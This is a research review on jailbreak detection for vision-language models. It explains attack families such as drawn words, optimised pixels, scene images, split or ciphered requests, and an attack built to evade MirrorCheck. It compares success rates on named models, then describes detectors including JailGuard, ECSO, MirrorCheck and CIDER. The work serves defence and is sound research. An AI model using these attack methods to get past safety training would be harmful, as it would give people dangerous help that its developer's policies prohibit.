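# Detecting jailbreaks of vision-language models without training on specific attacks

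## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and how detectors are scored

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. People use these models to read charts and scanned documents, ask about photographs, and operate software from screenshots. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway. The attacker can put it in the image, the text, or both.

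A jailbreak detector scores each input and flags it as a suspected jailbreak when the score passes a threshold. The obvious way to build one is to collect jailbreaks and train a classifier on them. Since 2023, researchers have also built detectors without collecting jailbreaks, hoping to catch attack methods not yet invented.

### From pixels to hidden states

Most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model (*LRCP*, 2026). In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, an open model from Alibaba, the encoder cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The projector then merges every four neighbouring patch vectors into one, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches and 256 vectors. The language model also handles text as vectors, one for each token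 (a word or a piece of a word). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the picture's vectors as entering the context like those of any other token. The same layers then process picture and words together.

LLaVA, another family of open models common in this research, has the same design and uses CLIP as its encoder, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Counting Circuits* (2026) calls this encoder a visual tokenizer because it turns a picture into a sequence that a language model can process alongside text.

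The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vectors for all positions in the input, mixes information between them and passes on an updated vector for each position. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. A position can usually draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's hidden state can reflect the whole input, including the picture. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, build their detector on the last-position vectors from every layer. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, each input produces about 131,000 numbers, or a quarter of a megabyte.

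The model processes the complete input in one pass, computing its hidden states, before it generates an answer token by token. A detector that uses these hidden states can therefore stop a request before any harmful text appears. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's hidden states, weights or gradients (measures of how its output would change if its internal numbers changed). Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface sees little beyond its answers.

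Newer models differ in how they take in images. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of its image encoder directly into the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters that replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder used in the larger versions. A detector that relies on the output of a separate image encoder could not be used on this model.

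### Safety training, jailbreaks and plain harmful queries

After a model has learned from its main body of data, safety training teaches it to decline requests that its developer's policies prohibit. Gemma's policies prohibit, among other things, hate speech, harassment, sexual material involving children, and instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Google DeepMind tested the finished models without safety filters, so the results describe the models alone. It reports very few policy violations for text or images.

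Refusals learned this way can fail when someone presents the same request differently. Liang and colleagues cite an attack from 2024 that got vision-language models to answer 96% of the questions in AdvBench, a public list of harmful questions. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "jailbreak" for such attacks to the first iPhone in 2007, when hobbyists began to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on the model's output, such as refusals. This definition excludes attacks in which a third party plants instructions in a web page or file that the model later processes.

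*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on text models, gives a more formal definition. The attacker takes a harmful prompt P that the safety-trained model would normally refuse, applies some transformation T, and submits T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response fulfils the intent of P. The response has to be judged against P because T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. For a vision-language model, the prompt is an image and text together, and T may alter either.

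In these terms, P on its own is a plain harmful query, a request made openly with no attempt to get around the model's training. The difference between a plain harmful query and a jailbreak is easy to test on a given model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data only from cases in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the jailbroken one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking a failure of invariance, because a surface change moves the model away from refusal while the harmful intent stays the same.

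*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that jailbreaks, refused inputs and harmless inputs form three clearly separable groups in the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5 and two other open models. Detectors could therefore use hidden states to identify successful attacks. But a boundary drawn only between harmless inputs and plain harmful queries may put jailbreaks on the harmless side, because jailbreaks form a group of their own.

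Detection is one of several defences against jailbreaks. Safety training changes the model's weights. A protective prompt adds standing instructions to the input, such as a reminder to refuse harmful requests. Steering alters the model's hidden states while it runs, as *TERM* (2026) does to restore refusals in the text model Llama 3.1. A detector leaves the model unchanged and flags suspected jailbreaks, and the operator decides whether to refuse them, log them or send them to a person.

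### What "without training on specific attacks" means

The phrase covers detectors that need quite different data, and papers are not always careful about which they mean.

The least demanding detectors apply a fixed rule and need at most a few reference examples to set it up. *HiddenDetect* (2025), for example, measures how strongly the model's internal representation of an input points in a chosen direction associated with refusal. This approach needs no training, but a person has to choose the rule, and a rule that works well on one kind of attack may work poorly on another.

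Other detectors learn only from harmless inputs. In this approach, called anomaly detection, the developer fits a description of normal inputs and the detector flags whatever departs from it. This requires no assumptions about what attacks look like, but the detector may also flag harmless inputs that are unusual, for example if users start sending a kind of picture that was absent from the fitting data (a distribution shift).

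Another group of detectors learns from plain harmful queries as well as harmless inputs. One example is Learning to Detect (LoD), by Liang and colleagues, which has two components. The first is a set of simple classifiers trained on 100 pairs of harmless and plainly harmful inputs. The harmful texts came from AdvBench, each with a matching synthetic image. The second is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input, here the classifiers' output, and then tries to rebuild it. Liang and colleagues fitted the autoencoder to 320 harmless inputs alone and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. They used no jailbreak method to fit either component.

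The last group of detectors trains on known jailbreaks as well as harmless inputs. *SALLIE* (2026) also uses hidden states, but it trains a classifier to separate malicious inputs, both jailbreaks and planted instructions, from harmless ones, in text and in images. Such a detector has attack-specific parameters, which are numbers fitted to examples of particular jailbreak methods. The detectors in the other groups have none, unless their developers chose the layers or threshold by checking results on jailbreaks, which also counts as using attack data.

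Some detectors are trained without examples of known attacks, mainly because new attacks keep appearing, even though such examples are the most direct evidence of what an attack looks like. Xu and colleagues list 34 attack methods for text models from 2023 to 2025 and 20 defences. They suggest that defences are fewer because an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to guard against all of them. A classifier trained on last year's jailbreaks may have learned features specific to those methods, such as a typical layout or a recurring phrase, and little that helps it detect an unseen attack, meaning a method absent from its training data. However, Xu and colleagues also observe that most attacks depend on human-guided strategies that recycle fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. Examples of known jailbreaks should therefore still help against the many attackers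 who reuse known methods, though how much worse a classifier trained on them performs on new methods has to be measured.

### Scoring a detector

In this example, two invented detectors each score the same ten inputs, five attacks and five harmless, between 0 and 1. A higher score means the input is more suspicious.

| Input | Kind | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.95 | 0.95 |
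| 2 | harmless | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3 | attack | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | attack | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | attack | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | attack | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The threshold is the score above which a detector flags an input. At a threshold of 0.50, detector A flags inputs 1 to 6. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks the detector flags, here five out of five, or 100%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs it flags, here one out of five, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here five out of six, or 83%. Precision depends on the mix of inputs as well as the detector, and it drops when attacks are rare.

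F1 combines precision and TPR in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Detector A's F1 at this threshold is 0.91. Suppose the operator cannot accept the false alarm on input 2 and raises the threshold to 0.92. The FPR falls to zero and precision rises to 100%, but A now detects only input 1, so its TPR falls to 20% and its F1 to 0.33.

TPR and FPR depend on the threshold, so researchers often also report AUROC, which doesn't require choosing one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. The ten inputs make 25 pairs of one attack and one harmless input. Detector A ranks 21 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. The four errors are all due to input 2. Perfect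 ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than harmless inputs.

Detector B also has an AUROC of 0.84. It too gets four pairs wrong, because attack 6 scores below four harmless inputs. With a threshold of 0.50, B catches four of the five attacks and raises no false alarms, while A can catch only one without false alarms. To catch all five, B would have to flag four of the five harmless inputs, while A would have to flag only one. AUROC does not reflect these differences because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose.

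For this reason some papers also report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, often 1%. Ten inputs are too few for this, because with five harmless ones the FPR can only change in steps of 20%. Measuring an FPR of 1% takes at least a hundred harmless inputs.

The gap between the measures also appears in real results. Liang and colleagues tested LoD on a LLaVA model against MML, an attack that splits its request between image and text. The AUROC was 0.96. To set a threshold for F1 without attack data, they scored about a hundred harmless inputs and chose the value that 90% of them fell below, accepting false alarms on roughly one in ten. F1 was 0.955, so the detector must have caught more than 90% of the attacks. At an FPR of 1%, it caught none. The MML attacks scored higher than most harmless inputs but lower than the top few per cent, much as most of detector A's attacks scored just below input 2.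 LoD therefore works very well against MML if the operator can accept false alarms on about 10% of harmless requests, but not if the limit is 1%.

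## How image-borne and text-borne jailbreaks differ for a defender, 2023 to 2026

A detector can flag an attack only if it leaves a trace in what the detector examines. Some attackers write the whole jailbreak as text. Others alter an image's pixels, write the request inside an image, or add a picture of the request's topic. Attacks that split the request, such as MML, can make each half look harmless alone. A check that works well on one of these attacks may be useless on another.

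### Text jailbreaks with an image attached

A jailbreak written for text models may also work on the language model inside a vision-language model. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on ten open models. They used known text attacks to turn 2,000 harmful questions into 89,940 jailbreak prompts, then kept the 5,000 that worked on the most text models. Some use ready-made templates, some reword the question persuasively, and some include strings that an optimisation program found. The researchers paired each prompt with four kinds of image: blank, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture on the prompt's topic. These 20,000 pairs and another 8,000 that use image-based attacks make up their dataset, JailBreakV-28K.

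The text jailbreaks succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and the choice of image made little difference. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate was 60% with a blank image or a photograph, 62% with noise and 63% with a generated picture. No image-based attack succeeded more than 30% of the time on any model. Luo and colleagues conclude that text attacks are more effective. However, they had selected the text prompts, but not the image attacks, for their success on other models, so the comparison favours text.

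A defender has to examine the text to catch text-borne jailbreaks, because the image may be blank. A text filter can process the jailbreak but may not flag it. Chen and colleagues describe attackers who wrap a request in nested fiction, encrypt it, or split it into parts that each pass a filter. Machine-optimised strings are easier to catch because they look like gibberish. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) notes that a filter can easily detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

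### Optimised pixels

Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker has to improve a prompt by swapping one token for another and testing the result. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker with white-box access can use gradients to compute how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then adjust all the pixels at once.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two search spaces on MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. An image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions in this model. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, while they assumed a vocabulary of about 10,000 words for text:

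- image: 256^(3 × 224 × 224) ≈ 10^362,507 possibilities
- text: 10,000^32 = 10^128 possibilities

An attacker can follow gradients to search the larger space of possible images, whose size alone would not necessarily make the search easier. Qi and colleagues needed about 12 times as much computation to optimise text for the same goal.

Their attack, which detector papers call VAJM, optimised a single image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable. The image also led models to follow harmful instructions on other subjects, including murder, so an attacker could reuse it for many requests. The attack worked on three open models, and images optimised on one of them also affected the others. In one version, no colour value changes by more than 16 out of 255, and the picture still shows the original panda.

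JAMLLM, from 2024, also optimises an image. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that a newer attack of this kind, JaiLIP, nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. The researchers tested it on BLIP-2, which is now an old model.

A text filter may catch attacks that alter an image's pixels, even though it does not read the image. In VAJM, the altered image makes the model comply, but the harmful instruction appears openly in the accompanying text. A defender can also try to disturb the pixel pattern, which depends on exact values, by denoising the image and checking whether anything important changes. CIDER, a detector from 2024, compares image and text before and after denoising. *From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that CIDER caught 77% of JAMLLM attacks on LLaVA but only 1% of FigStep attacks,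 which use words drawn in the image.

### Drawn words and pictures of the topic

FigStep puts the harmful request into the image as legible words, and the text prompt neutrally asks the model to complete what the picture shows. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and no optimisation. Gong and colleagues report an average success rate of 82.5% on six open models. They attribute this to the language model having had safety training on text, while later training taught it to interpret pictures but not to refuse harmful requests in them.

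Denoising does little against FigStep because the letters in its images are much coarser than pixel noise and remain legible. A filter on the text prompt receives only the neutral instruction. Gong and colleagues found three other defenses ineffective: using character-recognition software to extract the words for a text filter, adding noise to the image, and changing the system prompt. They also built variants to get around character recognition, and another that cuts the picture into harmless-looking segments. Extracting the words works only if the software can read whatever the model can read.

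Other attackers depict the harmful request in an image. Each picture in MM-SafetyBench, a test set of 5,040 image-text pairs, shows a generated scene related to the harmful question, the question's keywords drawn as text, or both. HADES also combines scenes with drawn words, but it repeatedly refines the scene to make it more harmful. Its full version adds optimised pixels, so a defender may find traces of several methods in one image.

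Here the signal is the picture's subject, so an image classifier could flag a bomb, or a detector could compare the image with a list of harmful concepts. But people also ask harmless questions about pictures of weapons, and some harmful topics are hard to depict. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues) gives fraud and privacy violations as examples of harms that are hard to infer from an image alone.

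These test sets come in an explicit version, where the text states the harmful request, and an implicit version, where the text refers to the image instead. Wei and colleagues tested both with pictures that combine a scene and drawn words. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HADES succeeded in 85% of explicit cases and 67% of implicit ones, but on InternVL-Chat-19B it succeeded in 32% of explicit cases and 68% of implicit ones. A detector tested only on explicit cases could score well by reading only the text.

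### Requests split or disguised across image and text

MML replaces or encodes words in the request and draws the result in an image, so the model has to reconstruct the request from image and text. Wei and colleagues tested three versions, which succeeded in 64% to 68% of cases on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 25% to 31% on InternVL-Chat-19B. SI-Attack, which shuffles harmful instructions in text and image, reached 85% and 69% on the same models. JOOD blends pictures into unfamiliar mixtures, and FC-Attack presents the request as a flowchart.

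A filter that checks the text and the image separately may pass both. The text can be an ordinary instruction to interpret the image, and the image can contain scrambled words or look odd but harmless. The harmful meaning may appear only when the model combines the two. A defender then has to examine the hidden states where this happens, or the model's answer.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests four newer disguises, including a visual cipher that encodes the request in symbols, and compares each with a text-only counterpart to find out how much the image contributes. With five attempts per request on Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded for 41% of requests and the textual cipher for 11%. Azulay and colleagues take results like this as evidence that safety training on text does not automatically carry over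 to images.

Their other results are less one-sided. The visual version had the higher success rate in only 11 of the 23 comparisons across models and disguises. Riddles worked better as text on all five models with results for both versions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, they succeeded 40% of the time as text and 14% as images. Images therefore help an attacker in some cases, but much of the effect comes from the disguise itself. A small text classifier flagged most of the harmful answers to visual-cipher requests, because the answers are in plain language.

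UMK, another attack from 2024, optimises an image and text together. It needs white-box access to a model, as VAJM does, and leaves traces in both inputs. Denoising could disturb the image, and a perplexity filter might flag the text. Since the attacker tuned the two parts to work together, disturbing one may be enough to break the attack.

### Whether the model still recognises the harm

All these attacks pass through the model's hidden states, so a detector that monitors those states could in principle cover every family. This requires the hidden states to differ between a jailbreak and a harmless request. Some researchers had argued that they often do not, because adding an image disrupts the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues call this the safety perception failure hypothesis. They object that its evidence comes from implicit cases, where the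 attacker has both changed the wording and added an image. The new wording could explain the result, and the image might not convey the harm clearly.

Wei and colleagues therefore studied explicit cases, in which the harmful text stays the same and only an image is added. Even a blank image raised the jailbreak success rate of HADES requests on LLaVA-1.5-7B by about 28 percentage points. The model's hidden states still fell into three groups: harmless inputs, harmful requests it refused, and harmful requests it answered. Harmful and harmless inputs differed along the main direction of variation, while refused and answered harmful requests differed along the second. Linear classifiers could tell the three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the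 harm but fails to refuse.

To measure what the image does, they averaged the last-position hidden states of jailbreaks and of refused requests at each layer, and took the direction from one average to the other:

d = (μ_jailbreak − μ_refused) / ‖μ_jailbreak − μ_refused‖

They then ran each input with and without its image and calculated how far the image moved the hidden state h along this direction:

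s = (h(image, text) − h(text alone)) · d

Dividing s by the length of the whole movement gives a score between −1 and 1. If an image moves the hidden state by 10 units and 3 of them lie along d, the score is 0.3. Jailbreaks typically scored above 0.3 and harmless inputs below 0.1. Both the score and the jailbreak success rate rose when the researchers reduced the noise in a harmful picture, and when the picture matched the text more closely.

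They also tested whether this direction affects the model's behaviour. When they shifted the hidden states of refused requests along it, 68% to 80% of the requests became successful jailbreaks. Removing the component along this direction reduced the success rate, and they built a defence called JRS-Rem on this result. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem lowered the success rate of HADES attacks with scenes and drawn words from 85% to 12%.

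This is good evidence that explicit jailbreaks remain detectable in the hidden states of these models, but it is weaker evidence for attacks that keep the harm out of the text. It is unsurprising that the hidden states still reflect a harmful request when the text makes it openly. For implicit cases, Wei and colleagues show that the direction separates jailbreaks from refused requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers, but a detector also has to separate jailbreaks from harmless inputs. Azulay and colleagues offer some support for detecting implicit attacks, in an analysis they call preliminary. They replaced harmful objects in pictures with harmless ones and found that Qwen3-VL-8B still represented the original, dangerous concept in its later layers, while the activity associated with refusal was lower.

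A detector based on the direction d would still depend on attack data, because Wei and colleagues computed d from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refused requests. It also would not work on text-only jailbreaks, since it measures the effect of adding an image.

It is also unclear how much the attack families share inside the model. Wei and colleagues found similar directions in three datasets, but all three used scenes and drawn words. Gan and colleagues searched for individual neurons (single numbers in the hidden states) that move the model from a harmful answer towards a refusal when switched off. On LLaVA, only 12% of the neurons they found for JAMLLM also appeared for FigStep, while 48% appeared for JailBreakV-28K. A detector fitted to drawn words may therefore miss much of the effect of optimised pixels.

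### Success rates by model

Gan and colleagues report that FigStep succeeded in 91.2% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 and 92.3% on Janus-Pro, but only 1% on a model they label Qwen-VL, apparently Qwen2-VL-7B. JAMLLM's success rate varied less, from 65.7% on the same Qwen model to 96.4% on Janus-Pro. The rate for the text-heavy JailBreakV-28K ranged from 41.1% on MiniGPT-4 to 88.1% on Janus-Pro.

Such figures depend heavily on the test. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MMJ-Bench*, ran FigStep on six models and had two judges, GPT-4 and a classifier from the HarmBench test set, decide which answers were harmful. Luo and colleagues used a third judge, Llama Guard. The table compares FigStep's success rates, in per cent:

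| Model | Luo and colleagues | Weng and colleagues, GPT-4 | Weng and colleagues, HarmBench | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.4 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 12.0 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 1.0 (apparently Qwen2-VL) |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | not tested | 19.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

The estimates for LLaVA-1.5 range from 8% to 91%. The studies used different harmful questions and judges, but the judge alone can change the result considerably. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe a picture's harmful content without answering the request, and that GPT-4 classifies this as harmful while the HarmBench classifier may not.

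A low rate also does not mean a model is safe. Gan and colleagues interpret FigStep's failure on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-4 as inherent resilience. Weng and colleagues found from MiniGPT-4's replies that it had misunderstood the task and apologised for being unable to generate images. A more capable version might understand the request and answer it. An "attack" in a detector test may therefore be an input that the model would never have answered, so researchers need to state whether they count such failed attempts.

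Azulay and colleagues provide measurements on models that were recent in early 2026. They counted an attack as successful only if most of three AI judges found that the answer fully complied, so their rates are likely to be lower than those of more lenient studies. The percentages below are for the best of five attempts:

| Model | FigStep | HADES | MM-SafetyBench (scene and words) | Visual cipher |
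|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 11.0 | 44.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 | 32.0 | 60.8 | 87.4 |

The older attacks still worked on some of these models. FigStep, published in 2023, succeeded for nearly half of the requests on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Qwen model, but for only 4% on GPT-5.2. The newer cipher was far more effective than FigStep on Gemini 3 Flash. A detector that performs well on the 2023 and 2024 test sets may therefore catch attacks that a particular model already resists and miss attacks that work on it.

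*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compares attacks with and without images on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. It reports the odds of a successful attack, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds for Pixtral Large were about 10 times those for Claude with images and 13 times with text alone. The odds for GPT-5 were 1.7 times those for Claude with images and 1.2 times with text alone. The four models ranked in the same order in both settings, so a model that resists text attacks better than another may well resist attacks with images better too.

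### Which checks could see which attacks

The checks in this table are those that could work in principle, given where each attack leaves its signal.

| Attack family | Examples | Where the signal lies | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreak with an image attached | Most of JailBreakV-28K | The text; the image may be blank | Text filter; perplexity filter for optimised strings |
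| Optimised pixels | VAJM, JAMLLM, JaiLIP | Fine pixel pattern, often beside an openly harmful text | Comparison before and after denoising; text filter |
| Drawn words | FigStep | Legible words in the image | Character recognition followed by a text filter |
| Picture of the topic | MM-SafetyBench, HADES | The picture's subject and its relation to the text | Image classifier; comparison with harmful concepts |
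| Split or disguised request | MML, SI-Attack, JOOD, FC-Attack, visual cipher | The combination of image and text | Hidden-state detector; filter on the answer |
| Joint optimisation of image and text | UMK | Pixel pattern and unusual text | Denoising; perplexity filter; hidden-state detector |

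## 2023 and 2024: detectors that compare a model's inputs and outputs

JailGuard, ECSO, MirrorCheck and CIDER appeared between December 2023 and July 2024. They use the input, altered copies of it, and the protected model's answers, without needing the model's hidden states. Each applies a rule based on an assumption about how attacks differ from harmless requests, rather than a classifier trained on jailbreaks.

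### JailGuard: altered copies and diverging answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that attacks are fragile. An attacker usually has to tune pixels or build an elaborate template to make a jailbreak work, so a small change to the input may break it. The same change should have little effect on the answer to an ordinary question. For example, slightly blurring an image optimised for an attack may turn a harmful answer into a refusal, whereas a slightly blurred holiday photo still shows a beach.

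In the 2025 journal version, JailGuard processes an image input as follows:

1. It makes eight altered copies by randomly rotating the image, blurring it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. The protected model answers each copy.
3. JailGuard converts each answer to a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. It then computes the cosine similarity S_ij of every pair of answers, which is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and lower the more they differ.
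4. It divides each row of the similarity table by the row's sum. The result, Q_i, describes how answer i relates to all the answers.
5. It compares every pair of rows using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D_ij = Σ_k Q_i(k) × log(Q_i(k) / Q_j(k))

6. It flags the input if any D_ij reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images.

Suppose there are only three copies, and the model gives two similar harmful answers and one refusal. The harmful answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the refusal. Their rows are (1, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 1, 0.4), and the divergence between them is only about 0.005. The refusal's row is (0.4, 0.4, 1), and its divergence from a harmful answer's row is about 0.31, so JailGuard flags the input even though only one answer deviates. If the model refuses every copy, the answers hardly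 diverge, so JailGuard uses a separate rule to flag any input for which all the answers contain refusal phrases.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 with 1,000 image inputs, of which 600 were harmless and 400 were attacks that had succeeded against the model. Half of the attacks used optimised pixels and half used drawn words from MM-SafetyBench. JailGuard caught 88% of the attacks with a precision of 74%, so it also flagged about 124 of the harmless inputs, an FPR of 21%. It classified 83% of all inputs correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 60%.

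Many of the false alarms came from open-ended requests, such as asking for chat group names, because the model's answers to these vary even when the request isn't altered. Making more copies did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with 200 image inputs, using 32 copies instead of 2 raised the TPR from 60% to 100%. But for most kinds of alteration, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, because each extra copy of a harmless request adds another chance of an unusual answer.

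Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their dataset, including attacks, to choose the threshold and mix of alterations for this version of JailGuard. They then reported results for the whole dataset, so the 83% does not measure performance on unseen attacks. They warn that it may not hold for such attacks.

JailGuard also depends on the protected model's safety training, because disrupting a jailbreak changes the answer much only if the model then refuses. In *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested JailGuard on five models with images optimised by Qi and colleagues' method. It detected 94% of the attacks on GPT-4V but only 40% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 32% on InstructBLIP. Even on GPT-4V, it gave little protection. The model already resisted these attacks, and their success rate rose slightly with JailGuard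 in place. Weng and colleagues found JailGuard the least effective of the defences they compared, and they too suggest that its reliance on the model's safety training may be the reason.

### ECSO: the model judges its own answer

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, also relied on the model's safety training. They assumed that a model can recognise a harmful answer once it has written one, and that it refuses more reliably when there is no image. They did not assume that attacks are fragile.

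Gou and colleagues had evidence for both assumptions. They gave five open models the questions from VLSafe, a set of 1,110 openly harmful questions paired with harmless images. Four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without the images. They also collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and asked the models to classify them. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B were right more than 95% of the time, with or without the image.

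ECSO combines the two findings. With F for the model, v for the image and x for the user's text, it has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer: draft = F(v, x).
2. The model judges the draft: verdict = F(v, "is this answer to x harmful?"). If the verdict is no, the user receives the draft.
3. If the verdict is yes, the model describes the image with the user's question in mind: caption = F(v, "describe the image, given x").
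4. The model answers again without the image: answer = F(no image, x and caption).

Step 2 is the detector. The model answers yes or no, so there is no numerical threshold. Steps 3 and 4 replace the usual refusal. If an attacker has drawn a harmful request in the image, the caption should contain the drawn words. The model then receives the request as text, and its safety training on text can apply.

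Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on LLaVA-1.5-7B with eight of the 13 topics in MM-SafetyBench. It raised the share of harmless answers from 48% to 90% for images of drawn words, and from 49% to 86% for images that combined scenes with drawn words. (The paper gives starting averages of about 32%, but its per-topic results average 48% and 49%, which match the improvements it reports.) Gou and colleagues left out the other five topics because models answered those questions harmfully even as plain text, so the result covers only topics on which safety training already worked for text.

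On VLSafe, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers from about 20% to 92%. The share was still 86% when the image was kept alongside the caption in step 4, so most of the gain must have come from the self-check and the new prompt, which tells the model to answer harmlessly and ethically. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful material.

Across five models and three sets of ordinary questions, the self-check wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of answers as harmful. A false alarm is less disruptive to the user than with other detectors, because the model still answers, using a description of the image instead of the image itself.

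ECSO's self-check can in principle catch any kind of attack, provided that the model can recognise the answer as harmful. Gou and colleagues name this reliance on the model as the main limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared the self-check with JailGuard on MiniGPT-4, and the self-check caught only 34% of the attacks, with an FPR of about 5%. However, they applied it to the inputs, while Gou and colleagues designed it to judge answers, so this is not a full test of ECSO.

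### MirrorCheck: a picture regenerated from its caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) looks for a mismatch between an image and the model's description of it. It assumes that an attacker changes the pixels to make the model describe something that isn't there. For example, the model might describe a plate of food when a person would still see a dog.

MirrorCheck asks the protected model for a caption and passes it to Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. An image encoder, usually a version of CLIP, then converts the original and the generated picture into vectors. MirrorCheck flags the input if the two are not similar enough:

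flag if cos(E(original), E(generated from caption)) < τ

Fares and colleagues decided against the simpler method of comparing the image directly with the caption because models that match images with text handle positions and verbs poorly and may treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words.

Each MirrorCheck experiment used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and altered versions of them designed to make the model produce an unrelated caption. With one CLIP encoder, the average similarity for the model BLIP was 0.70 for unaltered photographs and 0.39 for altered ones. With this encoder, MirrorCheck correctly classified between 73% and 98% of images on four models, compared with 50% for guessing. On MiniGPT-4, the model closest in design to those in jailbreak research, accuracy was only 63% to 66% with any of the encoders. The average similarities for that model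 were much closer, at 0.62 for unaltered photographs and 0.53 for altered ones.

These results also depended on keeping the encoder secret. One of the attacks had altered the images with a particular CLIP encoder. When MirrorCheck used the same encoder, the altered images scored higher than the unaltered ones on the model UniDiffuser, and accuracy fell to 39%. In a separate test, Fares and colleagues built an attack to evade MirrorCheck. When MirrorCheck used a single encoder, its accuracy was 55% if the attacker knew which one and 90% if not. With five encoders, all known to the attacker, accuracy was 75%.

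MirrorCheck needs no training, but Fares and colleagues set its threshold τ to maximise the difference between TPR and FPR on a validation set, which requires examples of attacks. More importantly, none of the attacks they tested was a jailbreak. A jailbreak has to make the model comply with a harmful request, and it can do this even if the model describes the image correctly. FigStep works only if the model correctly reads the words drawn in the image. Stable Diffusion could then generate a similar picture from an accurate caption, and MirrorCheck would miss the attack. If Stable Diffusion drew the words badly, MirrorCheck might flag the image, but it might also flag harmless screenshots and documents.

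### CIDER: similarity before and after denoising

Xu, Qi and their co-authors, who had tested JailGuard, designed CIDER to detect jailbreaks that use optimised pixels. They assumed that the optimisation puts some of a harmful request's meaning into the image. An encoder would then place the image closer to the request than it would an ordinary photograph, and denoising the image should move it away from the request.

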